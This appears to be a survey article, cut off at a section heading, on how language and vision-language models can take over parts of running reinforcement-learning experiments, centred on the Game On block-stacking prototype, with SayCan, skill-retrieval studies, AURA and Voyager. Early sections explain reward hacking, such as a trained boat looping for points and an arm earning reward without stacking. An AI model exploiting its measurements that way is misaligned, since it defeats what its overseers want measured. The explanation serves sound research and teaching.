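# How far language and vision-language models can run reinforcement-learning experiments

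## What a reinforcement-learning experiment is and what the person running it does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train programs that control robots or play video games. Since 2022 they have also used it at scale to further train large language models that have already learned to predict text.

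The program does the learning, but the person running the experiment has to choose the tasks, check whether attempts succeeded, watch the measurements, repair what breaks and decide when to stop. Researchers have begun to hand parts of this work to pretrained language models, which read and write text, and pretrained vision-language models, which also take in images or video. *Game On* (Zhang, Lampe and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) presents a first prototype that covers much of this work for a simulated robot. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts a group of language-model agents in charge of watching and repairing the training of another language model.

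Such an experiment involves two models. The learner is the policy or model being trained, and the experimenter model is the pretrained model that does part of the person's work. How well the experimenter model performs depends heavily on the part it is doing, so the parts need exact descriptions first.

### One arm and three blocks

The robot task of Zhang and colleagues will serve as a running example. A simulated arm with seven joints and a gripper stands over a basket that holds a red, a green and a blue block. The arm has to learn to stack the red block on the blue one.

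At every time step, the arm's controller receives an observation (here, a camera image and the joint angles) and sends an action (a movement command). The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In practice it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1. For this task, the reward rises as the centre of the red block approaches a point 4 centimetres above the blue one, but it drops to 0 whenever the gripper's sensor detects that it is grasping something. Without that condition, the arm could earn the full reward by holding the red block in the right spot without stacking it.

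That trick would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the task. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, recall a classic example from a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The trained boat circled a small area, picked up the same items again and again, and never finished the race. This can happen because the experimenter can measure only a stand-in for what they want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which the experimenter cares about, from the proxy reward, which the training maximises.

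One attempt at the task, from reset to end, is an episode (also called a rollout or trajectory). The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, although many experiments give later rewards less weight. An evaluation episode of the stacking arm lasts at most 400 steps, so the return cannot exceed 400. An arm that takes 100 steps to place the block and then leaves it alone earns roughly 300. Even an excellent policy therefore stays below the maximum, by an amount that differs between tasks. An experimenter who does not know that amount cannot tell from the height of a curve alone whether learning is complete.

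A run is one training process from launch to stop. During a run, the software logs measurements and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the learner's weights and any other state needed to resume training from that point. A learning curve plots one of the measurements, such as the return, against the number of training steps. A flat stretch of the curve is a plateau. Training has converged when continuing it would bring no material improvement, which a plateau alone does not show.

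### When the learner is a language model

The same vocabulary applies to language models, with some changes. Yang and colleagues describe these changes, as does Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

| | Stacking arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera image and joint angles | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | A movement command | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
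| Episode | Up to 400 steps in the simulator | Usually one complete answer |
| Reward | At every step | Usually once, for the finished answer |
| Starting policy | Often random weights | A pretrained model |

If the language model works as an agent that runs code or calls other tools, an episode can stretch over many turns.

The reward comes from a grader. The grader may be a fixed rule that compares the final answer with the known one, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a reward model, which is a separate model that scores the answer. Graders have flaws, and the model being trained can exploit them through reward hacking, as in the boat race.

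Many of the language-model experiments in this field use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The learner writes a group of answers to the same question, and the grader scores them all. GRPO then compares each answer with its own group. If answer i received the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

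The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The simplest grader, which *VeriGate* (2026) uses, gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so the update reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

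If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. The choice of questions therefore matters. If a learner solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight answers will be wrong in about two groups out of three. If it solves the problem half the time, all eight will score the same in fewer than one group in a hundred.

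Two further terms control how far training moves the policy. GRPO compares the new probability of an answer with its probability under the policy that generated it, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so moving the policy far on a single batch does little to improve the objective. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which applies over the whole run, measures how far the learner's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, multiplies the result by a setting β, and subtracts it from the objective. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the learner closer to the starting model but leaves it less freedom to increase its reward. The penalty guards against reward hacking, though some recent training recipes omit it.

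Entropy measures how spread out the learner's choices are. Suppose only two words could come next. If both are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69; at 90 to 10 it is 0.33; if one word is certain, it is 0. The KL distance from the even split to the 90-to-10 split is 0.37. Some narrowing is normal as a model learns. But if entropy collapses too early, the answers in a group become nearly identical and get similar scores, so the model learns nothing from them.

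### The decisions, in order

The person running an experiment makes eight kinds of decision, roughly in this order, but in practice revisits them many times.

1. Propose a task. The experimenter looks at the objects or problems available and at what the learner has managed or failed so far. A task far out of reach produces episodes that all score near zero, and a mastered one adds little. Either way the cost is compute.

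2. Place it in a curriculum, meaning the choice and order of the tasks on which the learner trains. Success rates help here, and so does learning progress, the change in performance on a task over a stretch of training. An experimenter can also ease a task by starting episodes near the goal, say with the red block already in the gripper. Moving on too soon leaves the learner with tasks on which it hardly ever scores; moving on too late spends compute on what it already knows.

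3. Split the task into skills. For this the experimenter needs the current state of the scene and the skill library, the stored set of named behaviours that the learner can already carry out. A three-block tower becomes "stack red on green", then "stack blue on red". A bad split can fail even when every skill works alone, and the experimenter may then retrain skills that were never at fault. Language-model training on single answers has no close counterpart to this step.

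4. Judge the attempts. The evidence may be the simulator's internal state, a video or a written answer. In many experiments the verdict is itself the reward, so a failure marked as a success teaches the learner to repeat the failure.

5. Read the curves. Returns, losses, entropy and evaluation scores all count, together with the run's settings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, give a simple trap: a curve may be flat at the start because the learning rate is still warming up from a low value, which is no sign of convergence. Misreading it can end a healthy run.

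6. Diagnose faults. Curves show that something has changed but seldom why, so the experimenter opens sampled episodes, error logs and code. A jump in reward, for example, may send a researcher to the generated answers and from there to a broken grader. A wrong diagnosis leaves the fault in place while someone repairs a part that worked. A late one, as Tang and colleagues stress, wastes all the computation since the fault appeared.

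7. Change the recipe, the full set of choices that define a run: data, reward, learning rule and settings. Such an intervention needs a diagnosis and a stated expectation of what should improve. Some settings can change while training continues. Others, such as edits to the training code, require a stop and a restart from a checkpoint, which discards any progress made since that checkpoint. If several things change at once, nobody can say which of them helped.

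8. Stop. The run may have converged, or it may look so weak that another deserves its compute. The experimenter weighs the curve against the remaining budget. Stopping early forfeits a skill that was still developing. Stopping late costs compute, and sometimes performance too, since a policy can get worse with overlong training.

Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. Wasted compute shows up on a bill, which can be large. Lambert cites an extension of one run for the open language model Olmo 3 that took 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. A wrong lesson is harder to notice because the learning curve may rise while the behaviour gets worse, so someone has to look at the episodes.

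Evaluation noise alone can produce a false result that survives the whole experiment. Across repeated evaluations of unchanged models, the Olmo team measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the science test GPQA and 0.25 on the mathematics test MATH. A one-point gain from a single evaluation might therefore be real on MATH but is weak evidence of improvement on GPQA. An experimenter who keeps whichever change scored best is selecting partly for noise, and will build the next experiment on the result.

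### Three levels of automation

An experimenter model can take part in any of these decisions with more or less authority.

At the lowest level, the model reads the records of a run and gives advice that cannot affect it, because the run has finished or will continue regardless. To test how well their model judged convergence, Zhang and colleagues let training continue and asked afterwards at which point the model would have stopped it. Mistakes do little harm here, and the rest of the curve can reveal them.

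At the next level, the model makes decisions within limits set by a person. In the system of Tang and colleagues, the researcher specifies the initial model, the data, the objective, the budget and the permitted tools. While the run is live, the agents may alter rewards, losses and data selection or repair code. They may not change the evaluation protocol, and the researcher still decides on new objectives, additional data sources and the budget for later stages. The researcher doesn't have to watch the run, because the limits hold regardless and the fixed evaluation lets them check the results afterwards.

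At the highest level, the model works unsupervised. It chooses the goals and measurements as well as the settings, and no person reviews its conclusions before further experiments rely on them.

A model's reliability figures need to be read alongside the authority it would have, because the same accuracy is more useful at some levels of authority than at others. A model that wrongly declares convergence in one check out of ten is useful as an adviser. If it can stop a run itself and checks twenty times before the run has actually converged, it will stop too early with a probability of about 88 per cent, assuming its errors are independent.

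### What "without fine-tuning" allows

An experimenter model works without fine-tuning if it keeps the weights its developer released. Its prompt may contain anything, including instructions, worked examples, records retrieved from earlier runs, and the output of tools such as a code interpreter. A system may also query the model repeatedly or use several copies of it in different roles. By this definition, Zhang and colleagues use no fine-tuning, although their prompts contain between one and six worked examples each. They describe their approach as zero-shot, a term that often means "without examples".

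An experimenter model does not count if it has been trained further on learning curves, robot videos or past interventions. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, test how well released language models forecast training runs and also train a small model to do so, but only the released models count. The learner's weights change in every experiment, even when the learner is also a language model.

The condition also does not cover what the experimenter model was trained on before its release. The training text may well have included papers, code and public logs from experiments much like the one the model has to run.

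## A first prototype covering most of the experiment, from task proposal to skill retrieval

The stacking arm comes from one of the first attempts to hand most of an experiment to a single pretrained model. In *Game On*, Zhang and colleagues gave four of the experimenter's jobs to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model that Google released in 2024. It proposed a task, split it into skills, found those skills in the library, and judged whether training had converged. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind the models of late 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a model would get wrong in the same role today. But some of the prototype's failures came from how its parts fit together, and a stronger model alone would not fix those.

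### Three modules

The curriculum module consists of Gemini, its prompts for proposing tasks, decomposing them and retrieving skills, and a record of past successes and failures. The embodiment module holds the skill library, runs the arm, stores the episodes and trains the policy. The analysis module shows Gemini the learning curves. The curriculum and embodiment modules exchange text and images in a Google Meet call, where a person can read along and step in. One Gemini instance can direct several simulated arms at once.

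The learner is a separate network of 140 million parameters. It receives the name of a skill as text along with its observations, so the same network can carry out "lift green" or "stack red on blue". It learns offline from stored episodes, which lets software relabel each episode with the reward that every known skill would have earned at each step, whichever skill the arm was executing. An episode in which the arm drops the block it should have stacked still holds usable data on reaching and lifting. Rewards written later can also be applied to old episodes.

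Zhang and colleagues wrote rewards for 24 basic skills, counting each colour combination separately. The skills include opening and closing the gripper, grasping anything, reaching a block, hovering above it, lifting it, holding one block over another, and stacking. The training data were about a million episodes from an older experiment, in which another agent had practised stacking one block on another in all six combinations. Performance had stabilised after 1.5 million training steps, and they then froze the policy and let Gemini direct it.

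### One tower, from proposal to execution

In one example scene, all three blocks lie in the basket. The proposal prompt contains a description of the robot, a list of criteria, two worked examples, the current camera image, and the tasks completed and failed so far. Zhang and colleagues adapted the prompt from Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. The criteria call for one short phrase naming a task that is new, not too hard, and ideally composed of skills the arm already has. Before answering, Gemini must list every spatial structure that the visible blocks allow. Neither worked example shows three blocks, to avoid revealing the answer.

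Gemini listed lines, separate blocks, and towers of two and three levels, straight or slanted. It noted that the arm could already build all the two-level towers and proposed a three-level tower with blue on red on green.

The decomposition prompt adds the list of available skills, but Gemini may write the steps in its own words. Here it wrote that the arm should stack red on green and then blue on red. When Zhang and colleagues sampled plans for this task at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, they got the same two-step plan and also one with eighteen steps. Only the short plan builds the tower, though they present the two as plans of differing complexity. The long one starts from the same reasoning, that red goes on green first, but then has the arm stack green on red and later blue on red.

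To retrieve skills, the system asks Gemini one question per step. The prompt contains the step, the whole library and one worked example, and Gemini has to return the matching entry word for word. This is trivial for the tower because the steps already use the library's wording. It mattered more in another test, where Gemini wrote its plan as a sentence and the software split it at the commas into three fragments, one of which was "and grasp anything". Gemini still matched all three to sensible skills. If a step matches nothing or the software cannot parse an answer, the system discards the plan and starts again.

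Ten simulated arms then receive the skill names. Each arm runs each skill for 20 seconds, then switches to the next whether or not the skill is finished. The two-step tower therefore takes 40 seconds, and the eighteen-step plan would take six minutes. This crude timing is tolerable because the blocks stay where they are. Each arm runs a plan five times, so every plan yields 50 episodes.

A plan counts as a success if the reward rises above 0.5 for every skill in it and above 0.95 for the last one. Taken literally, this rule doesn't check whether the plan achieved its goal. One of the plans for a red-blue-green tower ends by moving above the blue block and opening the gripper, and an open gripper satisfies the last step wherever the red block lands. With a larger skill library, Gemini proposed laying the blocks side by side in a line, but then decomposed this task into steps for building a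 tower. If the robot had built that tower, the line would have been recorded as completed.

Gemini uses the record to propose the next task, so a bad decomposition can add a false entry about what the arm can do. In one log, the record listed four completed and seven failed attempts at three-level towers, and Gemini proposed the tower again, giving the need for practice as its reason. Under this rule, some of the four attempts marked as completed may not have produced towers.

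### What the new episodes taught the arm

Zhang and colleagues collected 25,000 episodes this way, which implies about 500 plans at 50 episodes per plan. Gemini made only 27 distinct proposals, mostly to stack two pairs of blocks or to put one block next to another. Decomposition expanded these into 102 distinct skill sequences. Zhang and colleagues encouraged variety by using two temperature settings and hiding the stacking skills in some runs, so that Gemini had to assemble stacking from simpler skills.

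To measure whether the new data were more diverse, they converted camera images and joint readings into vectors and grouped these into five clusters. They then computed the distances between vectors and from each vector to its cluster.

| | Earlier episodes | New episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images, distance to one another | 0.571 | 0.625 |
| Camera images, distance to cluster | 0.380 | 0.473 |
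| Joint readings, distance to one another | 0.815 | 0.901 |
| Joint readings, distance to cluster | 0.369 | 0.551 |

The cluster distances rose most, but they are the weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues fitted the clusters to the earlier episodes, and almost any data of a different kind would lie further from them. The distances between vectors, which do not have this problem, rose by about a tenth. The instructions also became much more varied, with the same kind of distance rising from 0.287 to 0.555 once the new set was added to the old, though the old set had only six instructions.

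Zhang and colleagues wrote rewards for three more kinds of structure: a three-block tower, a pyramid with one block resting on two, and an inverted pyramid with two blocks resting on one. To test whether the new episodes helped the arm learn more, they fine-tuned the policy twice, once on the earlier episodes alone and once on a mixture in which the new episodes made up half of every batch. The mixture gave better results on every family of skills they plotted, and with it the policy learned to build pyramids. They then added the pyramid skills to the library, collected another 15,000 episodes and trained again, which substantially improved the policy's performance on pyramids.

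The policy never learned to build towers. It could stack green on red from a fresh start, but often failed when it had just stacked red on blue. No episode in the earlier data had begun where another skill ended, so the policy had not been trained on the state from which the second stack started. This is a general problem for plans that combine separately trained skills, and robotics researchers now test for it. *ManiUnit* (2026) measures each skill from its normal starting state and again after a shift of the robot's base or joints.

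Gemini never proposed a pyramid, but failed towers often collapsed into something like one, and relabelling turned those episodes into pyramid data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to separate the tasks a system attempts during data collection from the tasks it sets out to learn.

The experiment doesn't show how much Gemini contributed to the improvement, because one policy trained on 25,000 extra episodes and the other on none. No control arm collected the same number of episodes with random skill sequences or a script, so it is still unclear whether Gemini chose better tasks than chance would have. A script would have been easy to write, since three blocks make only six towers and looping through them needs no language model. It would presumably have knocked over as many towers and produced its own pyramids. The comparison does support the more modest claim that chaining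 existing skills yields useful data and that a released model can do the chaining.

### The convergence check and the work left to people

For the convergence check, Gemini received a plotted reward curve and six worked examples, and answered yes or no with a short reason. Zhang and colleagues scaled every plot to the maximum return of 400 but did not tell the model how much of that each skill could reach. They ran the check after training, on curves cut off at different points, so they already knew how each curve continued. Some simple skills declined late in training, which they attributed to overfitting.

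As training went on, Gemini judged more skills to have converged, starting with the easy ones. It also called convergence too early, mostly at plateaus. It judged "place blue on green" finished at 300,000 steps and "stack red on green" at 400,000, though both reward curves later rose further. Its judgments were unstable on irregular curves, such as the one for "lift red". Zhang and colleagues remark that a person who did not know the final reward would be misled in the same way. That is plausible, but they did not test any people and, unlike later tests of curve reading, they report no error rate.

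Judging a skill converged too early would do more damage in the full design than it did here, because the skill would stop training and enter the library half-learned, and other plans would then build on it. To imitate a growing library, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini only the skills it had judged converged at 200,000, 500,000 and 800,000 steps, and examined its plans without running them. The earliest library had six skills. Asked to grasp the green block with these, Gemini planned to move above the block and close the gripper. It had only the name of the skill "above green" to go by. The reward for that skill puts the gripper 10 centimetres above the centre of the block, so the gripper would have closed without touching it.

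People did the rest. They wrote every reward, chose the three new structures, made the worked examples, set the 20-second timing and decided how to mix old and new data. The design allows new skills to enter the library automatically, but that requires a reward for any task Gemini might name, and Zhang and colleagues thought a learner could too easily exploit the reward models of 2024. People therefore also limited the tasks Gemini could choose.

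### Splitting a goal into steps the robot can carry out

The problem of decomposing a task into skills predates this prototype. A good plan has to reach the goal, use only skills that exist, and ensure that each skill can work from the situation in which it starts. A language model has a lot of information about the order of everyday actions, but none about a particular robot unless someone supplies it. For example, when asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot can't use one.

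Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, solved part of this by never letting the model write a free-text plan. Their system, SayCan, controlled a mobile kitchen robot. For every available skill, the language model PaLM gave the probability that the skill's description would come next in a plan for the user's instruction. A second function estimated whether the skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplied the two:

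score(skill) = p(description of the skill | instruction and steps so far) × p(success | skill, current state).

The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added it to the list of steps and scored the options again, until "done" scored highest. The feasibility estimate came from reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and later rewards are not discounted, the expected return from a state is the probability of success.

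Suppose the user wants an apple, and the language model gives "pick up the apple" 0.5 and "find an apple" 0.3. If no apple is in view, picking one up might succeed with probability 0.05 and finding one with probability 0.9. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and had three people rate each plan. SayCan planned correctly for 84 per cent of the instructions and carried out 74 per cent. Without the feasibility score, it planned correctly for only 67 per cent. When the model wrote its plan freely and software matched each step to the most similar skill, the plans were correct for 74 per cent.

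The gap was widest on eleven instructions where the right plan depended on what the robot had already done, such as whether it was holding the can. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, the free-text version four, and the version without feasibility scores two. On the fifteen instructions that spelled out the task in plain, structured language, the free-text version planned one more correctly than SayCan. So most of the benefit of feasibility scores comes from knowledge of the current state, and a vision-language model that sees the scene, as Gemini did, may recover some of that benefit without them.

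A feasibility score might not have helped with the towers in *Game On*. The score is learned from data, and the data contained no second stack on top of a first, so the estimate would have been a guess in the states that mattered. A deeper problem is that SayCan was built to serve a user, where it makes sense to attempt only what will probably work, while an experimenter collecting training data also needs attempts that will probably fail. The arm learned to build pyramids from heaps that would never have been produced if the system had declined to build towers.

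Restricting the plan to the library has another drawback. SayCan always picks from its list of skills, so it cannot indicate that a skill is missing. A person has to notice the gap and then supply a policy, a feasibility estimate, a description and an example for the prompt. Ahn and colleagues did this for drawers. The system then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but carried out only a third of them, because the chained drawer movements failed. A plan written in free text can include a step that no skill in the library covers.

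Planning for robots remains unsolved, even with newer models. *Plan-Bench* (2026) tests 28 vision-language models on reasoning and multi-step planning for physical tasks, separately from execution errors. It finds that all of them are still limited, though the larger models are more promising.

### Matching a step to a skill, and noticing that none fits

If the steps are in free text, the system has to map them to skills. One method that takes little compute uses embeddings. A model turns each text into a vector, and the system picks the skill whose vector is closest to that of the step. This works for very large libraries because the system can compute the skill vectors in advance. It is less reliable when small differences in wording matter. "Stack red on blue" and "stack blue on red" contain the same words, so their vectors may be close together even though the results are opposite.

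Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini instead, and told it to pay attention to the arrangement of objects that each skill produces. They say this was more robust than embeddings but give no figures for the comparison.

In their design, a failed retrieval is useful information. If the model asks for a step and the library has nothing like it, the next round of training should perhaps add it. The prototype discards such plans because it has no reward for the missing skill. Its retrieval prompt can also hide gaps in the library. The prompt instructs the model to return the most similar entry, with no option to answer that nothing fits, so a model that follows it will return the closest skill even when that skill is wrong.

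*Uni-Skill* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the check a separate step. Before planning, the model checks whether the basic skills are enough to carry out the instruction and, if they aren't, describes what is missing. The system then searches more than 10,000 clips, cut from 350 hours of robot video, for similar movements and uses them as examples for plotting the new motion. It needs no reward function, so it avoids the obstacle that stopped Zhang and colleagues.

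The system succeeded 41 per cent of the time on ten simulated tasks outside the basic skills, compared with 1 per cent for a planner confined to a fixed skill library. When Xie and colleagues switched off the step that adds skills, their system also failed at most of these tasks. However, they had trained the planning model on 106,000 samples of robot code, so their results do not show how well a released model would notice missing skills.

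Adding skills helps only if the new skills are sound. In *World Action Agent* (2026), a robot system directed by a vision-language model succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time without a skill library, 43.3 per cent with a starting set of written skills, and 75.6 per cent after the system revised and extended that set from experience. A reviewing model checks each new skill. In one case it rejected a draft of a skill that switches on a stove, because the draft counted any movement of the knob as success.

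### When the library grows

The library in *Game On* held about forty entries, including towers and pyramids. A system that acquires skills by itself would pass that number quickly. Most tests of larger libraries have used software agents, whose skills are files of written instructions rather than trained policies. Choosing a skill from a list of descriptions is much the same problem for both kinds of skill, although carrying it out is different.

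Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to name the right one for a task. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20 per cent at 200. Li fits the decline with

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ),

where n is the number of skills, α the accuracy with few skills, κ the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ the steepness of the fall. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ about 92 and γ 1.72, which gives 90 per cent at 20 skills and 20 per cent at 200. These are old models and the exact thresholds will have moved.

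Similarity between skills, the cause that Li identifies, is more likely to remain a problem. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li added one similar skill for each, such as computing an average alongside computing a sum, accuracy fell by 7 to 30 per cent. With two similar skills for each, it fell by 17 to 63 per cent. A block-stacking library consists largely of similar skills, since many differ only in the order of the colours.

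More recent models fail differently, often by opening no skill. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 82 software tasks, along with the skills each task needed and up to 10,000 irrelevant skills. The models could open any listed skill while they worked. With no irrelevant skills, they opened 73.6 per cent of the skills they needed. With 1,000, they opened 27.4 per cent, and in about half of the runs they opened none. They rarely picked a wrong skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) finds the same pattern in much smaller libraries. Most of the loss appears as the library grows from one skill to ten, mostly because the model calls no skill.

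The models could still recognise the right skills. When Liu and colleagues gave them the same list of 1,000 distractors and asked only for a selection, the models named 73.9 per cent of the needed skills. Models have trouble when they must choose skills and do the task at the same time. The length of the list is not the main reason, because on ten of the tasks, replacing the irrelevant descriptions with meaningless filler of similar length raised the share of needed skills that the models opened from 18 to 63 per cent.

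This supports the arrangement in *Game On*, where retrieval is a separate question. Liu and colleagues also compare embeddings with questions, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. The figures are the percentages of needed skills that each method selected when it could choose at most five.

| Irrelevant skills | Language model reads the list | Embedding search | Embedding search, then language model |
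|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 87.9 |
| 1,000 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 81.9 |
| 10,000 | too long to run | 62.0 | 72.2 |

Embedding search looks better here than it is because it always returns five skills, whether or not they are needed. With 100 irrelevant skills in the library, 44 per cent of its selections were correct, against 85 per cent for the combined method, in which a language model writes several search queries for different parts of the task and then chooses from the results. The combined method still missed more than a quarter of the needed skills in the largest library.

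*SkillDAG* (2026) notes that similarity search can miss a skill that another skill depends on, because the needed skill's description may not resemble the task. It therefore gives the model a graph of relations between skills to query. On *SkillRet* (2026), a large benchmark, even the strongest ready-made search models had limited success. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, concludes that hierarchies, graphs and a second ranking based on the skills' full text all delay the point at which retrieval breaks down, but nobody has compared them under the same conditions.

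Software agents can often solve tasks without the right skill. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three tries fell only from 51.6 to 38.6 per cent, because a capable model can work out a missing procedure for itself. A robot arm whose policy has never learned to lift a block can't do this, so a missed retrieval should reduce a robot's performance more.

The largest robot library in this group of studies worked fairly well. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a real arm 1,000 tasks with a single demonstration each. Their system uses the wording of the request to narrow the library to one kind of movement, then compares the object's shape and position with those in the stored demonstrations. It succeeded in 78 per cent of 2,000 attempts at the taught tasks. The researchers traced 22 per cent of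 the failures, or roughly one attempt in twenty, to retrieval.

Most of those errors involved partly hidden objects or small parts that the shape comparison overlooked. The requests followed a template that named the movement, so the system did not have to interpret free-text steps like Gemini's. Its difficulty, which text-only tests leave out, was that a robot can identify the right kind of skill and still pick a demonstration that does not suit the object in front of it.

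A skill library can also be larger than it needs to be. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) compares a robot's full set of skills with five basic movements: going to a point, moving relative to it, grasping, releasing and waiting. In 520 pick-and-place trials, the five movements succeeded 423 times and the full library 415 times. The planner used named skills mainly for opening drawers and pushing objects. This suggests that an experimenter that adds skills automatically should check whether existing skills already cover a proposed one before training it.

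### Retrieving past experiments

An experimenter also draws on earlier runs. *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025) retrieves information about these from a database of reward functions, training settings, results and user comments. The learner is a policy for a humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall, and the experimenter model is GPT-4.1 in several roles.

A user describes a task, such as walking outdoors over uneven ground. One agent searches the database for similar runs and another selects the useful ones. A third writes a curriculum of several training stages, and a fourth turns each stage into files that specify the rewards, the random variations in the simulated physics and the training settings. Software checks the format of the files before training begins. After each stage, a feedback agent reads the measurements and may change the next stage or end the sequence. At the end, the user judges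 the policy, and the whole record goes into the database.

Zhu and colleagues generated 100 curricula and counted how many passed the check and started training. The rate was 99 per cent for the full system, 38 per cent for the version without the database, and 7 per cent for a single agent doing all the writing. Without the format check, about 53 per cent of runs failed. Two earlier language-model systems, CurricuLLM and Eureka, reached 31 and 8 per cent, but Zhu and colleagues tested these on different robots with different prompts. The measure is also undemanding, since a run that starts may still teach the robot nothing.

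To test the quality of the policies, Zhu and colleagues ran five rounds of curriculum writing and training, starting with an empty database. In the first round, the policy did worse than one trained on rewards designed by human experts. By the last round, it scored about four times as high as the expert baseline for staying upright and about three times as high for following speed commands. A version that started with the experts' rewards ended up worse than the one that started with an empty database. They suggest that the experts' choices may have steered the model towards a local optimum. They also put a trained policy on the real robot without further training, and it walked outdoors and recovered from pushes.

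This result has a similar weakness to the one in *Game On*. Each round brought more records, but also another attempt and new comments from the user, and there was no control arm with five attempts and no database. The 38 per cent figure shows that retrieval helps the model write files that run, but not that it made the robot walk better.

Zhu and colleagues report other limits. In preliminary trials, vision-language models could tell little from videos of the robot except whether it had fallen, so the feedback agent works mostly from numbers. Moving to another robot still requires manual changes to the code. Errors in users' evaluations, or a lack of variety among the stored runs, can carry over into later curricula. The success record in *Game On* has the same weakness, though it uses a loose reward threshold, rather than a person's judgment, to select entries.

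## Proposing new tasks that are feasible, useful and different

A skill library and a record of past runs show what a learner can already do, but the experimenter still has to decide what the learner should try next. In *Game On*, people narrowed that choice in advance because they had rewards for only a few structures. Other systems leave more of the choice to the experimenter model, and some let the model write the simulator code for the tasks it proposes.

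### Four tests for a proposal

A proposed task is worth training on if the learner has some chance of success, has not mastered the task and has not practised something nearly identical, and if the result can be checked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly requires generated reasoning problems to be solvable, varied and matched to the learner's current ability.

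Suppose the block-stacking arm can build every two-block tower and has often failed to build the tower of blue on red on green. The proposal "arrange the blocks tidily" passes three of the tests, because the arm can move blocks, has not mastered this task, and has nothing similar in its record. But "tidy" has no definition that can be checked by measuring the blocks' positions, so the episodes would earn no meaningful reward.

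Other proposals fail for different reasons. Balancing a block on one corner is new and easy to check, but the gripper can't do it. Lifting the green block and putting it back may not be in the record, but it is too easy to be useful because the arm would succeed on its first attempt. Building the failed tower two centimetres further to the left is almost the same as the attempts already made.

A task that nobody can check also has no success rate, so the experimenter cannot tell whether it is too easy or too hard. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that generated tasks may then swing between trivial and too difficult for the learner to gain anything from them. For written problems without a known answer, one workaround is to keep only those that a model answers consistently, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

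### Voyager: naming the next task

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to choose tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. For each task, GPT-4 writes a program that controls the character, and the system stores working programs in a skill library. *Voyager* does not train a policy, but *Game On* later adapted its task-proposal prompt for reinforcement learning.

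The prompt sets the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. Like the version in *Game On*, it includes past successes and failures and asks for one task that is new and not too hard. It also lists the character's possessions and surroundings. The task must follow a fixed form, such as crafting a certain number of a certain item, and GPT-4 may repeat an old task only if the character needs more materials.

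Another rule limits tasks to those whose success can be checked. The version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues could not read images, so the result of a task had to show up in the character's inventory or other status data. The prompt therefore forbids all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, which removes much of the variety from a game that is largely about building.

Wang and colleagues also kept the early proposals simple by holding back information at the start. The first prompts cover only equipment, position, nearby blocks and the most basic items in the inventory. Later prompts add nearby creatures after five completed tasks, and health, hunger and the time of day after fifteen.

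The character found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random curriculum, it found 93 per cent fewer. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. They attribute this partly to the fact that it ignored the character's current situation.

*Game On* lacked this kind of comparison, but random task selection is easy to beat in Minecraft. Tools there must be made in a strict order, so many randomly chosen tasks are out of reach. GPT-4's training data probably also included many guides to the game. Even so, it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, an item that did not exist in the game.

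### OMNI-EPIC: writing the task as a program

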